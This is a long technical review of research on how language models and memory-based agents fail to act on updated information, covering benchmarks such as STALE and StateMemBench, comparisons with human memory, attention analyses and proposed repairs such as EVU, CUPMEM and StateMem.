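An agent that receives a failure message or sees its score fall still has to work out what has changed. Ordinary news is usually more specific. If a colleague writes that builders have closed Room 4 until Friday, the agent can infer that the review can't take place there, as long as it connects the two facts. Researchers have mostly tested this ability with long records of conversations between a user and an assistant. The news is already in the record when the request arrives, so failing to look for it can't explain the errors of a model that reads the whole record.

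### News that doesn't mention what it changes

Chao and colleagues built their STALE test, released in May 2026, from 400 pairs of statements. In each pair, the later statement implies that the earlier one is outdated. Half concern a single attribute, such as the user's home city, and in the other half, a change to one attribute affects another. Language models wrote the statements, and at least one researcher reviewed each pair.

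Each statement appears in its own short conversation, among 48 unrelated ones. The full record averages about 152,000 tokens for both kinds of change, so length can't explain a difference between them.

In one example, a user loves their daily 10-mile bike ride to the office. Later they complain that a doctor wants them to keep a leg cast on for at least six more weeks. The model then receives three requests:

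- The direct question asks whether the user still commutes by bike.
- The misleading request assumes that they do and asks for a scenic cycling route to work tomorrow.
- The ordinary request mentions neither the bike nor the cast. The user has a mandatory meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there.

Chao and colleagues date the requests to a time when the news should still apply, in this example before the cast comes off. They send each request separately, so the model never sees its answers to the other two.

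### Knowing about a change and using it

The table shows how often four models passed when they received the whole record. Chao and colleagues added the Claude Opus 4.6 results on the project's code page.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same attribute** | | | | |
| Direct question | 92% | 76% | 50.5% | 35% |
| Misleading request | 30% | 4% | 10% | 2% |
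| Ordinary request | 71% | 39% | 42.5% | 29% |
| **Change that spreads** | | | | |
| Direct question | 69% | 42% | 21% | 9% |
| Misleading request | 14% | 3.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Ordinary request | 55% | 23% | 36.5% | 17% |
| **Overall** | 55.2% | 31.3% | 28.3% | 15.7% |

When both statements concerned the same attribute, Gemini passed the direct question in 92% of scenarios but the ordinary request in only 71%. So in at least 21% of scenarios, it could tell that the old fact no longer held but did not give advice that fit the new one.

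Opus 4.6 sometimes gave suitable advice without recognising, when asked, that the old fact was out of date. On changes that spread, it passed the ordinary request in 36.5% of scenarios and the direct question in only 21%, so this happened in at least 15.5% of scenarios. Some of these passes could be luck, since a taxi is a sensible suggestion for a mandatory meeting whether or not the user has a broken leg. Repeating the ordinary requests with the news removed would show how often models pass by chance.

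The misleading request was the hardest for nearly every model, but it also measures how readily a model goes along with the person asking. If somebody asks for a cycling route weeks after the injury, the model might conclude that the leg has healed. Pointing out the conflict would be better, but a model that complies hasn't necessarily kept the old belief.

All four models did worse when a change in one attribute affected another, as the situation-model explanation predicts. *MEME*, another memory benchmark, reports a more extreme result for six memory systems. They retrieved unchanged facts adequately, but on average answered 2.9% of questions correctly when they had to work out how a change affected facts that depended on it.

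### Retrieving the news without relying on it

Many assistants store short notes and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to each request, rather than rereading the whole record. Chao and colleagues examined one such system, LightMem, which retrieved 20 notes per request and passed them to GPT-4o-mini.

| | Direct question | Misleading request | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notes included the new information | 77.5% | 77.5% | 67.8% |
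| The old information ranked first | 88.2% | 84.5% | 25.5% |
| The answer was wrong although the notes included the new information | 56.1% | 99.0% | 78.6% |

LightMem's errors began when it stored the update. It compared each new note with the three most closely related old ones, which included the outdated fact 60.5% of the time. But it marked only 3.3% of those outdated notes for changes, so both versions usually stayed in memory.

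In one scenario, the user says they are based in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities at a new place in Austin. When asked directly, the system answered that the user had moved to Austin. When asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and gave advice about Seattle. It also failed the ordinary request, but the 20 notes retrieved for that request contained nothing about Austin, so retrieval was at fault.

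GPT-4o-mini is a weak model. Without LightMem it scored only 8.7% overall, although it received both relevant conversations in a shortened version of the record. A stronger model might make better use of the same notes. Even with the new information among its notes, GPT-4o-mini got the direct question wrong more than half the time, so it often hadn't recognised the change. These figures therefore don't isolate failures to use a known change.

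*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a test in which the memory already recorded that the user's preference had changed. Without any repair, open-ended answers followed the current preference 30.8% of the time and returned to the old one 29% of the time. Returning to the old preference therefore accounts for fewer than half of the errors in that test. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) also describes answers in which the agent recognises the newer preference but the older one still partly influences its advice.

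### Where the models direct their attention

A model that built up a picture of the user as it read would connect the leg cast with the cycling when it reached the cast. Chao and colleagues looked for signs of this in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, using attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. They compared the attention that the request gave to the two relevant conversations:

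$$r_\ell = \frac{s_\ell(\text{request} \to \text{new conversation})}{s_\ell(\text{request} \to \text{old conversation})}$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the average share of attention that the request's tokens give to a whole conversation in layer $\ell$. A ratio above 1 means the request's tokens gave more attention to the news than to the outdated statement.

When processing the request, the models attended clearly more to both the old and the new conversation than to the unrelated ones next to them. But when reading the new conversation, they attended hardly more to the old one than to its unrelated neighbour. This suggests that the models mostly weighed the two statements against each other when the request arrived, not when they read the update. The ratio of attention on related conversations to attention on unrelated ones also tended to be higher when the models handled an ordinary request correctly,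 especially in the middle layers.

The evidence is only correlational. Each group had at most 20 examples, and attention weights don't fully determine what a model outputs. To test whether the balance of attention causes the errors, researchers would have to change that balance and see whether the answers change.

### Are the scenarios clear, and can we trust the judge?

Some STALE scenarios can be read in more than one way. In one, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. Chao and colleagues take this to mean that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

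The scenarios with spreading changes may be especially obscure. A language model wrote them under instructions to act as a mystery novelist who plants clues "without the reader immediately realizing it". Models' lower scores on these changes may be partly due to subtle clues, and a message about builders in Room 4 would be much plainer.

Reviewers rejected pairs that were only loosely connected. A model passes the direct question if it says the old fact *may* no longer hold, but on the ordinary request, the judge fails vague answers. In a truly ambiguous case, the best response may be to ask the user, which agents seem to do poorly. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested agents on conflicts they couldn't resolve from memory, and they were weakest at asking for clarification.

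Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. Chao and colleagues also graded 240 of them by hand, and the model's grades matched theirs 95.8% of the time. The model accepted only 2 of the 133 answers they marked wrong, but on ordinary requests it rejected 7 of the 42 they marked right.

That error rate affects the measured gap between knowing an update and using it. If the judge rejects one in six good answers to ordinary requests and passes no bad ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true score on same-attribute changes would be about 85% instead of 71%. Its gap with the direct question would shrink from 21 points to about 7. Qwen3.5-27B would rise from 39% to about 47%, still far below its 76% on the direct question. These corrections are rough because they rest on 42 answers, but they suggest the gap is much more certain for Qwen than for Gemini.

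The comparison between models may also be biased towards Gemini, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the requests and a smaller model from the same family marked the answers.

### Separating outdated answers from other mistakes

In August 2026 Fan and colleagues released StateMemBench. Its conversations state how facts depend on each other, which removes much of the guesswork. It has 322 questions across 234 scenarios about research, shopping and personal finance.

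In one scenario, a user sets a rule for their quarterly bonus. Anything under $1,900 stays in their checking account, anything over $6,200 goes into a retirement account, and amounts in between have other uses. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user says they are paying it into the retirement account. A later bonus is only $1,517, and the user asks whether they will pay it into the retirement account "like last time". The money should stay in checking under their rule.

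A program generates the events in each scenario and works out both the correct answer and the answer that a particular shortcut, such as repeating the last decision, would produce. A language model turns the events into a conversation. The judge can then classify each reply as the correct answer, the shortcut's answer, another plausible option or none of these. Marking answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish outdated answers from random mistakes.

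The scenarios cover five types of failure. The table gives the accuracy of two models that received the whole conversation, with reasoning turned off.

| Type | The tempting mistake | GPT-5.4 Nano | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Sticking to a decision after the facts behind it change | 17% | 10% |
| Salience | Choosing an option because people keep mentioning it | 57% | 6% |
| Sequence | Repeating a total after one of its inputs changes | 15% | 6% |
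| Compound | Several of these mistakes combined | 11% | 9% |
| Anti-trap | Changing an answer that is still right | 62% | 64% |

The anti-trap scenarios are a control. Without them, a system could score well by always distrusting old information, which is as bad as always trusting it.

Most wrong answers were the tempting ones (159 of 233 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 206 of 274 for DeepSeek V4 Flash). Only one of GPT-5.4 Nano's wrong answers and four of DeepSeek V4 Flash's were another plausible option. The rest matched none of the listed options.

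This apparently strong evidence for stale beliefs comes partly from how the scenarios were selected. Fan and colleagues kept a scenario only if a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the tempting answer in at least three of five attempts. For the anti-trap scenarios, which serve as the control, Haiku had to give the *correct* answer that often. Models similar to Haiku should therefore do badly on the first four types and well on the control, so the difference doesn't show a general bias towards old values. The scores also don't measure how often models make these mistakes in ordinary conversations.

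A salience error also differs from a stale belief, because the tempting option may never have been right. The sequence scenarios are closer to the example of the projector that stays booked for Room 4. In one, a user orders 10 snack packs a week and says that this makes 20 for two weeks, then cuts the weekly order to 7 and asks for the two-week total. A model that answers 20 has reused the old total instead of doubling 7.

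*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) reports that agents answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly when a fact in their memory had been corrected but an outdated conclusion drawn from it remained. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form and length gave 99.1%, so the extra text wasn't the problem.

### How common are outdated answers in earlier tests?

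Fan and colleagues also looked for outdated answers in benchmarks that weren't designed to catch them. On LongMemEval, a test of memory for conversations, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash only the conversations that contained the evidence needed to answer each question. It failed 36 of 306 questions. Two AI judges from different model families sorted the failures and agreed that 16 were "state drift", in which a model acts on outdated or incomplete facts. Those 16 make up 44% of the failures but only about 5% of all the questions.

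Even those 16 cases didn't all involve stale beliefs. In one, the user had three fish tanks, including a small one they had mentioned only once, and the model counted two, though nothing in the conversation had become outdated. The judges agreed on drift in just two of the eight failures on questions designed to test updated facts.

The AI judges didn't agree closely about which failures counted. DeepSeek's model put 64% of the 36 failures in this category and GPT-4o put 56% there, but they gave the same verdict on only 69% of cases. Two people checked 12 failures from several benchmarks, including six on which the AI judges had disagreed. One person found drift in one failure and the other found it in three, while the judge found it in six. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the judges' rates as upper limits.

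The rates also varied between tasks. In MemoryArena, which tests agents on series of connected tasks, the judge attributed 63.5% of shopping failures and 19% of travel failures to drift.

### Changing a definition, then changing it back

In data analysis, the user often states a change outright. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 analysis tasks with an average of 33 requests each. The agents wrote and ran code in a session that kept its variables from one request to the next. Some requests permanently changed a definition, some asked what would happen under a temporary assumption, and others returned to an earlier version of the analysis.

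| Kind of request | Example | Average accuracy (95% interval) | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | Call users with at least 10 sessions highly active | 44% (38–51%) | 52% |
| Update | Use 20 sessions from now on | 32% (27–38%) | 41% |
| Suppose | Recalculate with 5 sessions, for this request only | 29% (23–35%) | 37% |
| Restore | Go back to the original definition | 22% (17–29%) | 33% |

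Hidden clues don't explain these errors, because the user tells the agent what to do. The agent does have to find the earlier definition, since Xu and colleagues removed many reminders of what came before. If it had deleted old values, it couldn't restore the original definition, because the old value is the correct one here.

The kind of change may explain less of the order of difficulty than the table suggests. Accuracy also fell as a task went on, by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth. Requests to restore a definition probably came later on average, because a user can only restore a definition after changing it. Comparing the kinds of request at the same point in a task would separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its timing.

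Accumulated error is clearly part of the problem. OpenAI's Codex sorted 3,207 wrong answers by cause, and people who independently labelled 200 of them agreed with it 81.5% of the time. Among errors specific to long interactions, the most common was sound work built on an earlier wrong result, as the long-task explanation predicts. Codex also found that the agent had often chosen, updated or restored the wrong version of the analysis. Failures to recall or use relevant information were less common.

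An outdated value can also remain in the code session. If an agent has stored a list of highly active users based on 10 sessions, the list stays the same until the agent recalculates it. Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's code session once during each task but left the conversation intact. Later answers improved slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, and got much worse where it had been doing well. They conclude that clearing the session removes useful work along with errors.

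However, they grouped the tasks by accuracy on the same requests they then compared. By chance alone, the worst group would tend to improve on a second run and the best group would tend to decline. A second run without clearing the session would show how much of the pattern is due to chance.

### Are recognising a change and using it separate abilities?

Answering a direct question about an update and acting on it in an ordinary request are at least partly separate abilities. Qwen3.5-27B's gap between the two is too large for the judge's errors to explain, and the LongDS-Bench agents often failed even when the user had stated the change. But across the ten models that Chao and colleagues tested without a memory system, scores on the direct question and the ordinary request were strongly correlated, at about 0.91 for same-attribute changes and 0.86 for changes that spread. This may be because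 more capable models do better at both.

Agents often fail to recognise that a message contains an update. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), models asked to label users' messages often labelled an implied change as normal conversation. Models that labelled these messages more accurately also tended to be better at noticing the conflict in their own replies.

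How well a model applies a change may depend on what the request draws its attention to. The direct question asks whether the old fact is still true, which prompts the model to look for a change. The ordinary request gives no such prompt, and the misleading one points towards the old fact. In the EnvOS runs, the page showed the current value just before the agent acted, and the agent never used the old one. These results would make sense if models work out the current situation afresh for each request instead of keeping an updated picture of it. The attention results weakly support this explanation.

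STALE can't confirm this because it sends each request separately, so the model hasn't just stated that the user can no longer cycle when it plans the trip to the office. A better test would ask the direct question first and then make the ordinary request in the same conversation. If models then handled the request as well as the question, their problem would have been recognising the change without a prompt. If they still did worse on the request, they would be failing to use something they had just stated.

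## Does human memory explain the failures of language models?

Three of the four explanations come from experiments on people, and many of the results so far fit at least one of them. But a model can make the same kind of mistake as a person for a different reason. To find out whether the causes are the same, researchers have compared models with findings from psychology, given people and models the same tasks, and examined what happens inside the models.

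### The first value and the latest value

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models a stream of text that assigned between 3 and 300 values to each of 46 categories. The model then had to report either the first or the latest value of every category. Both questions followed the same text, so length can't explain a difference between the answers. (This paper is another version of the one described earlier, and its averages differ slightly.)

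Average accuracy on the first values stayed near 95% up to 50 values per category, then fell to 73% at 100 and 25% at 300. On the latest values, accuracy fell from 94% to 3%. All 39 models scored lower overall on the latest values than on the first.

The gap between scores for first and latest values varied widely. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 for first values and 170.3 for the latest, while o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. Empty or cut-off replies could explain o1's 22.0, which is exactly o4-mini's score for the latest values too. GPT-5's figures conflict with each other. Its first-value score equals o1's, but it was right only 38% of the time with 300 values, which should have limited its score to about 182.

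Larger models were better at reporting first values. Size accounted for 49% of the variation in those scores but only 6% of the variation in latest-value scores, and that 6% could be due to chance. Wang and Sun found that size did help models report latest values. The results may differ because Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the sizes of closed models.

At least one of the size estimates looks wrong. They list GPT-5 nano at 2,500 billion parameters, the same as GPT-5, although a "nano" model is presumably much smaller. It had one of the lowest latest-value scores, so overstating its size would hide a benefit of scale. Among the 13 open models in their table with published sizes, the rank correlation between size and score is about 0.75 for first values and 0.37 for latest values. With so few models, 0.37 is consistent with both no relation and the 0.67 that Wang and Sun found. Size probably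 helps more with first values, but it may well help with the latest values too.

### Do models reverse the human pattern?

In people, new learning usually disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning. Chattaraj and Raj conclude that language models show the reverse. They suggest this happens because each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which gives the earliest tokens influence over everything that follows. They didn't test this idea inside any model.

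Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that the human pattern depends on the task. Longer practice with the old material, or a change of category, can make old memories the greater problem for people as well. They also did not test people, which would be difficult because their longest stream would take nearly 27 hours at the pace of Venturino's fire-engine experiment, with a new value every seven seconds.

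The two questions may not be equally hard, either. The stream seems to open with one value for each of the 46 categories, so the first values form a tidy list. The latest values are scattered among older ones. If the updates come in random order, finding the latest value of every category means going back on average through about

$$46\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{46}\right) \approx 203$$

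updates. Models could therefore do better on first values simply because those are easier to pick out. Ending the stream with one value per category as well would make the comparison fairer.

### People and models on the same task

Other researchers have tested people and models on the same material, but with far fewer changes. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models on ten memory tasks. In one task, they read sentences about which cities various characters lived in, including some about a character moving to a new city. After every two sentences, they had to answer where one of the characters lived now.

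The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks, and people did much worse. For example, every model could repeat a list of 20 digits, while people managed 6.88 on average. But people saw each item only briefly and had to remember it, whereas the models could still read the text in their context when they answered.

The models also made different mistakes from people. When the researchers asked models to imitate a person with limited memory, 87% of the models' wrong digit lists had the right length, compared with 55% of people's.

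*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) used short stories in which someone tidies a room by moving objects between containers. When 48 people were asked to name an object's final place, their accuracy fell from 87.2% in the simplest stories to 65.0% in the most complex ones they read. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B stayed close to perfect. However, each object had at most one earlier place, so old locations could cause little interference.

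Models did worse than people in a different comparison. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on tasks including the N-back, where letters appear one after another and the person or model says whether each letter matches the one a fixed number of places back. A lure is a letter that matches one at the wrong distance. People and models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters. But with a distance of two, models also accepted 32.8% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7.1% for people.

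If the researchers had looked only at the effect of lures, the models would have seemed to make the same kinds of mistakes as people. Hou and colleagues conclude that finding the same effect in people and models doesn't establish that the same mechanism causes it. The choice of models and prompts clearly matters too, since the nine models that Wang, Tomlin and colleagues tested did almost perfectly on that team's version of N-back.

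Nobody appears to have tested people and models on the same long stream of repeatedly updated values, so the claim that people would do better on one is extrapolated from much shorter tasks.

### What a context keeps and a memory loses

People forget old values and sometimes replace them, but a model's context keeps every old value word for word unless the harness removes it. Gong (2026) points out in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* that if nothing is missing from the text, a model's limit must arise when it retrieves and uses an earlier item.

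This difference may explain another that Wang and Sun describe: people's recall usually levels off after a certain amount of interference, while models' accuracy keeps falling. They cite Oberauer and Vockenberg, whose participants made at most 20 replacements, so the evidence that recall levels off doesn't extend to the 400 updates that models received.

If old values fade, we still have reason to expect a plateau. Suppose the current value has a weight of 9 and each old value a weight of 1, as in the choice rule given earlier. After 100 changes, the current value is chosen only 8% of the time. If instead the most recent old value has a weight of 1 and each older one has half the weight of the one after it, all the old values together weigh less than 2. The current value is then chosen at least about 82% of the time, however many changes there are. Wang and Sun instead attribute the plateau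 to people unbinding outdated items before they take in new ones.

People can also partly forget on instruction, whereas telling models to forget barely helped in Wang and Sun's tests. Training can bring models closer to human forgetting. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) describes models that learned to withhold particular facts on request. It reports that they still produced the answer internally and switched to saying they had forgotten it only in the final layer, which the paper calls pretending to forget. That could be enough for an agent, because "Room 4" does no harm in the context if the agent reliably stops using it.

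### How attention chooses between old and new values

Most language models retrieve earlier text through attention. As the model processes each token, it gives every earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified model with one layer, in which the chance of copying a value equals its weight. If the current value has score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1$ to $s_k$, then, leaving out all other text,

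$$P(\text{current value}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

If the old values all have the same score, this is the choice rule again, with a weight $w$ that depends on how far the current value's score exceeds theirs. With a lead of 2 points, the current value is chosen 88% of the time against one old value, 51% against seven and 27% against 20. Unrelated text gets low scores, so adding it does little harm. The newest value doesn't automatically get the highest score, because with a common method of encoding position, scores can rise as well as fall with distance.

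Real models have many layers, but Guo and colleagues found signs of the same competition in them. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the researchers removed the attention heads (units that each compute their own set of weights) that favoured old values. This corrected 38.4% of old-value answers, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. Attention to old values therefore causes at least some of the errors.

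They also tried to repair the update itself by replacing part of Pythia's internal record of the new value with the matching part from a run in which the model had answered correctly. This fixed 92.8% of failures when the question came straight after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between. So a model can register a change correctly and still answer incorrectly later.

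Gong found a somewhat different problem in 15 models performing the N-back task. When these models missed a match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had still attended to the right letter in all but 7% to 16% of cases, depending on how far back the letter was. Making attention more selective hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters from the model's internal state improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons.

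In Gong's experiments, the models often found the right item but misread it because other letters mixed with it. In Guo and colleagues' study, the models gave too much weight to the wrong items. This difference may come from the tasks, since every room the review has been in matches the same cue in Guo's task, whereas only one letter is the right distance back in Gong's. In both cases, the correct information was still available inside the model, but competing items interfered with its use, as interference theories of human memory would predict.

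### How models keep track of changes

Models often have to work out the current state from a series of events, which is harder than choosing the latest room from a list. In Kim and Schuster's widely used 2023 test of this, objects start in numbered boxes and are then added, removed or moved. Drożdż and Heilbron recount that models trained only on text failed, even with 175 billion parameters, and that the first to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also been trained on code. In Drożdż and Heilbron's own more natural stories, a model with just 410 million parameters matched people on forced-choice questions, so the earlier failures may have been partly due to the puzzle-like wording.

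To answer such questions, a model first has to connect each name with its value. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found that models internally mark names and values with their order in the text, so they match the first box with the first object. When the researchers altered this mark, the models connected the name with a different value.

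The model could then update these connections as soon as it reads about a change. Oh and Demberg (2026) tested this with four Gemma and Llama models in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. A text might say that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and then that their contents were swapped. A reader with an up-to-date situation model would immediately think of the sock as being in Box R. The language models mostly kept the original connections and applied the swap only when asked about a box.

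In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for longer series of changes. They trained simple classifiers to read the contents of the boxes from CodeLlama-13B's internal state just before it answered. For the box in the question, the classifiers were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the task of identifying which box held each mentioned object, they were right less than 30% of the time, against 12% by chance. The model had evidently gathered the facts about one box once the question identified it. It might also have stored a fuller record of the boxes' contents in a form that simple classifiers can't read.

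Tang and colleagues found that when the text says an object has left a box, the model takes a shortcut: it attaches a mark that suppresses the object's name everywhere, not only for that box. An agent that worked this way could read that someone had taken the projector out of Room 4 and then leave Room 7's projector off an equipment list.

Models can learn to combine changes more systematically. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow repeated rearrangements of a set of objects. Some learned to merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merge the results, so that eight rearrangements take three rounds. Others first ruled out some outcomes with a shortcut based on whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Tang and colleagues suspect that models don't combine changes this way with the boxes because the text names each object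 that is moved, which makes the object easy to look up later.

Working everything out at the end becomes less reliable as updates accumulate. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models for the final number after a series of updates, without letting them write out the steps. The models got 84.9% of single arithmetic steps right, but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model got more than 10% right. Agents can usually write down intermediate results, and should do better than this when they do.

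These findings support the earlier suggestion that models often work out the current situation only when a request arrives. But most of the evidence on internal mechanisms comes from small or medium-sized models and very simple worlds.

### Layers that overwrite old values

Some newer models contain layers that do replace old values. Instead of consulting every earlier token, such a layer keeps a memory of fixed size, which works like a table of keys and values. The simplest way to store a new value is to add it to whatever is already there. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains why this fails: adding a value to an entry that already has one corrupts the entry. The delta rule avoids the problem by adding only the difference between the new value and the stored one:

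$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S$ is the memory, $k_t$ is the key, $v_t$ is the new value, and $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value the memory currently returns for that key. The model computes the number $\beta_t$ from its input, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of the difference between the new value and the returned value to write.

Suppose the values are room numbers and every key has length 1. The memory holds 4 for Thursday's review, and the new value is 7. Adding the two would give 11. The delta rule instead adds $\beta_t$ times the difference of 3, which gives 7 if $\beta_t$ is 1 and 5.5 if it is 0.5.

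*Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes how overwriting one entry disturbs others, depending on how far their keys overlap. If the key for Friday's review overlaps by half with the key for Thursday's, the same update raises Friday's stored number by 1.5, even though nobody has moved that meeting. Venturino's participants also had the most trouble with values of the same kind, although this doesn't mean that their brains used the delta rule.

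A related design, Gated DeltaNet, also lets the memory fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the fading affects the whole memory, so it weakens useful entries along with outdated ones. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives a small example in which overwriting or fading helps a model answer two later questions but makes it forget the answer to an earlier one. An agent that needed the review's old location to find the projector order could have the same problem.

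The memory's fixed size also limits retrieval, which gets worse once the text becomes long relative to the size of the keys, according to *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026). Many designs therefore combine fixed-size memory layers with ordinary attention. On a set of retrieval tasks reported in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), average accuracy was 29.9% with the fixed-size memory alone and 42.3% when the model also had attention to recent text.

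### Which human findings carry over

Of the findings on human memory, competition between values that share a cue is the best supported as a mechanism in language models. Guo and colleagues removed old-value errors by giving the old values different names, and reduced them by removing attention heads that favoured those values. But the similarity is general: in both cases, several memories are linked to one cue and the wrong one can be retrieved. Brains and attention layers may or may not compute this in similar ways.

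Fading, removal and gating describe human memory, and they don't apply to a model that reads its full history through ordinary attention. That leaves the updating-cost explanation as a claim about how agents behave. Delta-rule layers are closer to human updating because they change the contents of memory, but Chattaraj and Raj tested only transformers, so their results don't show how such layers affect stale beliefs.

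Research on situation models is more useful for designing tests than for describing what happens inside language models. It shows which consequences of a change a competent reader would notice, and therefore which ones a test should cover. The language models that Tang and colleagues studied, and those that Oh and Demberg studied, seem to reach their answers differently from a reader who updates a mental picture of the situation while reading.

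Many other designs from human experiments also make good tests, such as changing the kind of material partway through or including lures at the wrong distance. These designs separate possible causes in any system that must track changes. But experimenters need to record which wrong answers a model gives and how it handles the control items, because in the N-back task the models also differed greatly from people on ordinary letters, which were not meant to be difficult.

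## Which repairs work, and what they reveal about the cause

Each explanation suggests a different repair. If old values compete with new ones, removing the old ones from the context should help. If agents fail because they don't check again, making them check should help. If they have no representation of the current state, requiring them to write one down should help. Most published repairs do several of these things at once, so a higher score alone is weak evidence about the cause. Comparisons that change one part of a repair and keep the rest the same are more useful.

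### Writing down the current situation

Wang and colleagues, who found that agents often kept a wrong belief after reading evidence against it, tried to correct this with a method called Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU). EVU replaces the agent's growing history with a short written description of the situation. Before choosing each action, the agent writes what it expects its last action to have done, compares this with what it observed, and rewrites the description.

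EVU was tested in ALFWorld and two other text simulations, VirtualHome (household activities) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The table shows some of the success rates on tasks the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on expert runs | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
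| Qwen2.5-3B, trained with rewards | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Across all comparisons, agents that only received new instructions gained an average of 3.3 percentage points, while agents trained to use the method gained 10.4. The gains don't seem to come from extra thinking. When DeepSeek V3.2 had to reflect several times before each action in ALFWorld, it wrote slightly more reasoning than with EVU (153 tokens against 138) but succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%).

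Wang and colleagues think EVU works because the agent commits itself to a prediction, which makes a conflicting observation stand out. Their published formula doesn't fit this account, because it bases the estimate on the new observation as well as the agent's previous description and last action. The agent can therefore see the result while it writes what it expected. When the researchers measured agents' beliefs in cases where the agents had ignored an observation, the beliefs moved towards the truth during the estimate itself. This would be odd if the estimate were a real prediction, because the agents' expectations in those cases had been wrong.

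So the gains probably come from making the agent restate the situation with the new observation in view, as the situation-model explanation predicts. EVU also shortens what the model reads, which could account for some of the gain. But shortening the text is unlikely to be enough, because in the earlier tests, cutting the history to two turns left the wrong belief in place in 95% of cases.

### Marking facts as outdated when the news arrives

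EVU rewrites its description after every action, but an assistant with months of conversations needs a way to find which of its notes new information affects. Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM to do this and tested it on their STALE scenarios.

CUPMEM sorts its notes by subject, such as health or travel. When a new conversation arrives, a language model extracts possible changes and looks for affected notes, including those on related subjects. For example, if the user mentions moving house, it also looks for notes about their commute. It then decides whether to keep each affected note, mark it stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. When a request comes in, the system treats only active notes as current and rejects any assumption in the request that matches a stale note.

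| | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|
| **Same attribute** | | |
| Direct question | 30% | 91% |
| Misleading request | 0% | 78% |
| Ordinary request | 11% | 32% |
| **Change that spreads** | | |
| Direct question | 9.5% | 89% |
| Misleading request | 0% | 75% |
| Ordinary request | 1.5% | 43% |
| **Overall** | 8.7% | 68.0% |

Both columns use the same model, so the model could work out these consequences when the system made it look for them. On direct questions, there was almost none of the usual gap between simple changes and changes that spread. This is good evidence for the situation-model explanation. Storing notes wasn't enough for the gain, because LightMem also stores notes and uses the same model, but scored only 17.8%.

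CUPMEM did much worse on ordinary requests than on the other two kinds, which mention the old fact, so the system can compare it with its stale notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the whole record, did better than CUPMEM on ordinary requests, scoring 71% and 55%.

All 400 STALE scenarios contain a change. A system that marked far too many notes as stale could therefore score well, and the results don't show how often CUPMEM discards facts that are still true.

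Fan and colleagues have put their system, StateMem, through that test, because their benchmark includes cases where the old answer is still right. StateMem turns each message into short factual records and notes which records depend on which others. When a fact changes, it hides the old version from the answering model, and a fixed procedure flags every record that depended on it. The fullest results are for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

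| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole conversation | 14.9% |
| StateMem, extracting facts only | 17.4% |
| The same, also marking replaced facts | 29.8% |
| Full StateMem | 36.3% |
| Full StateMem without the dependency flags | 37.3% |
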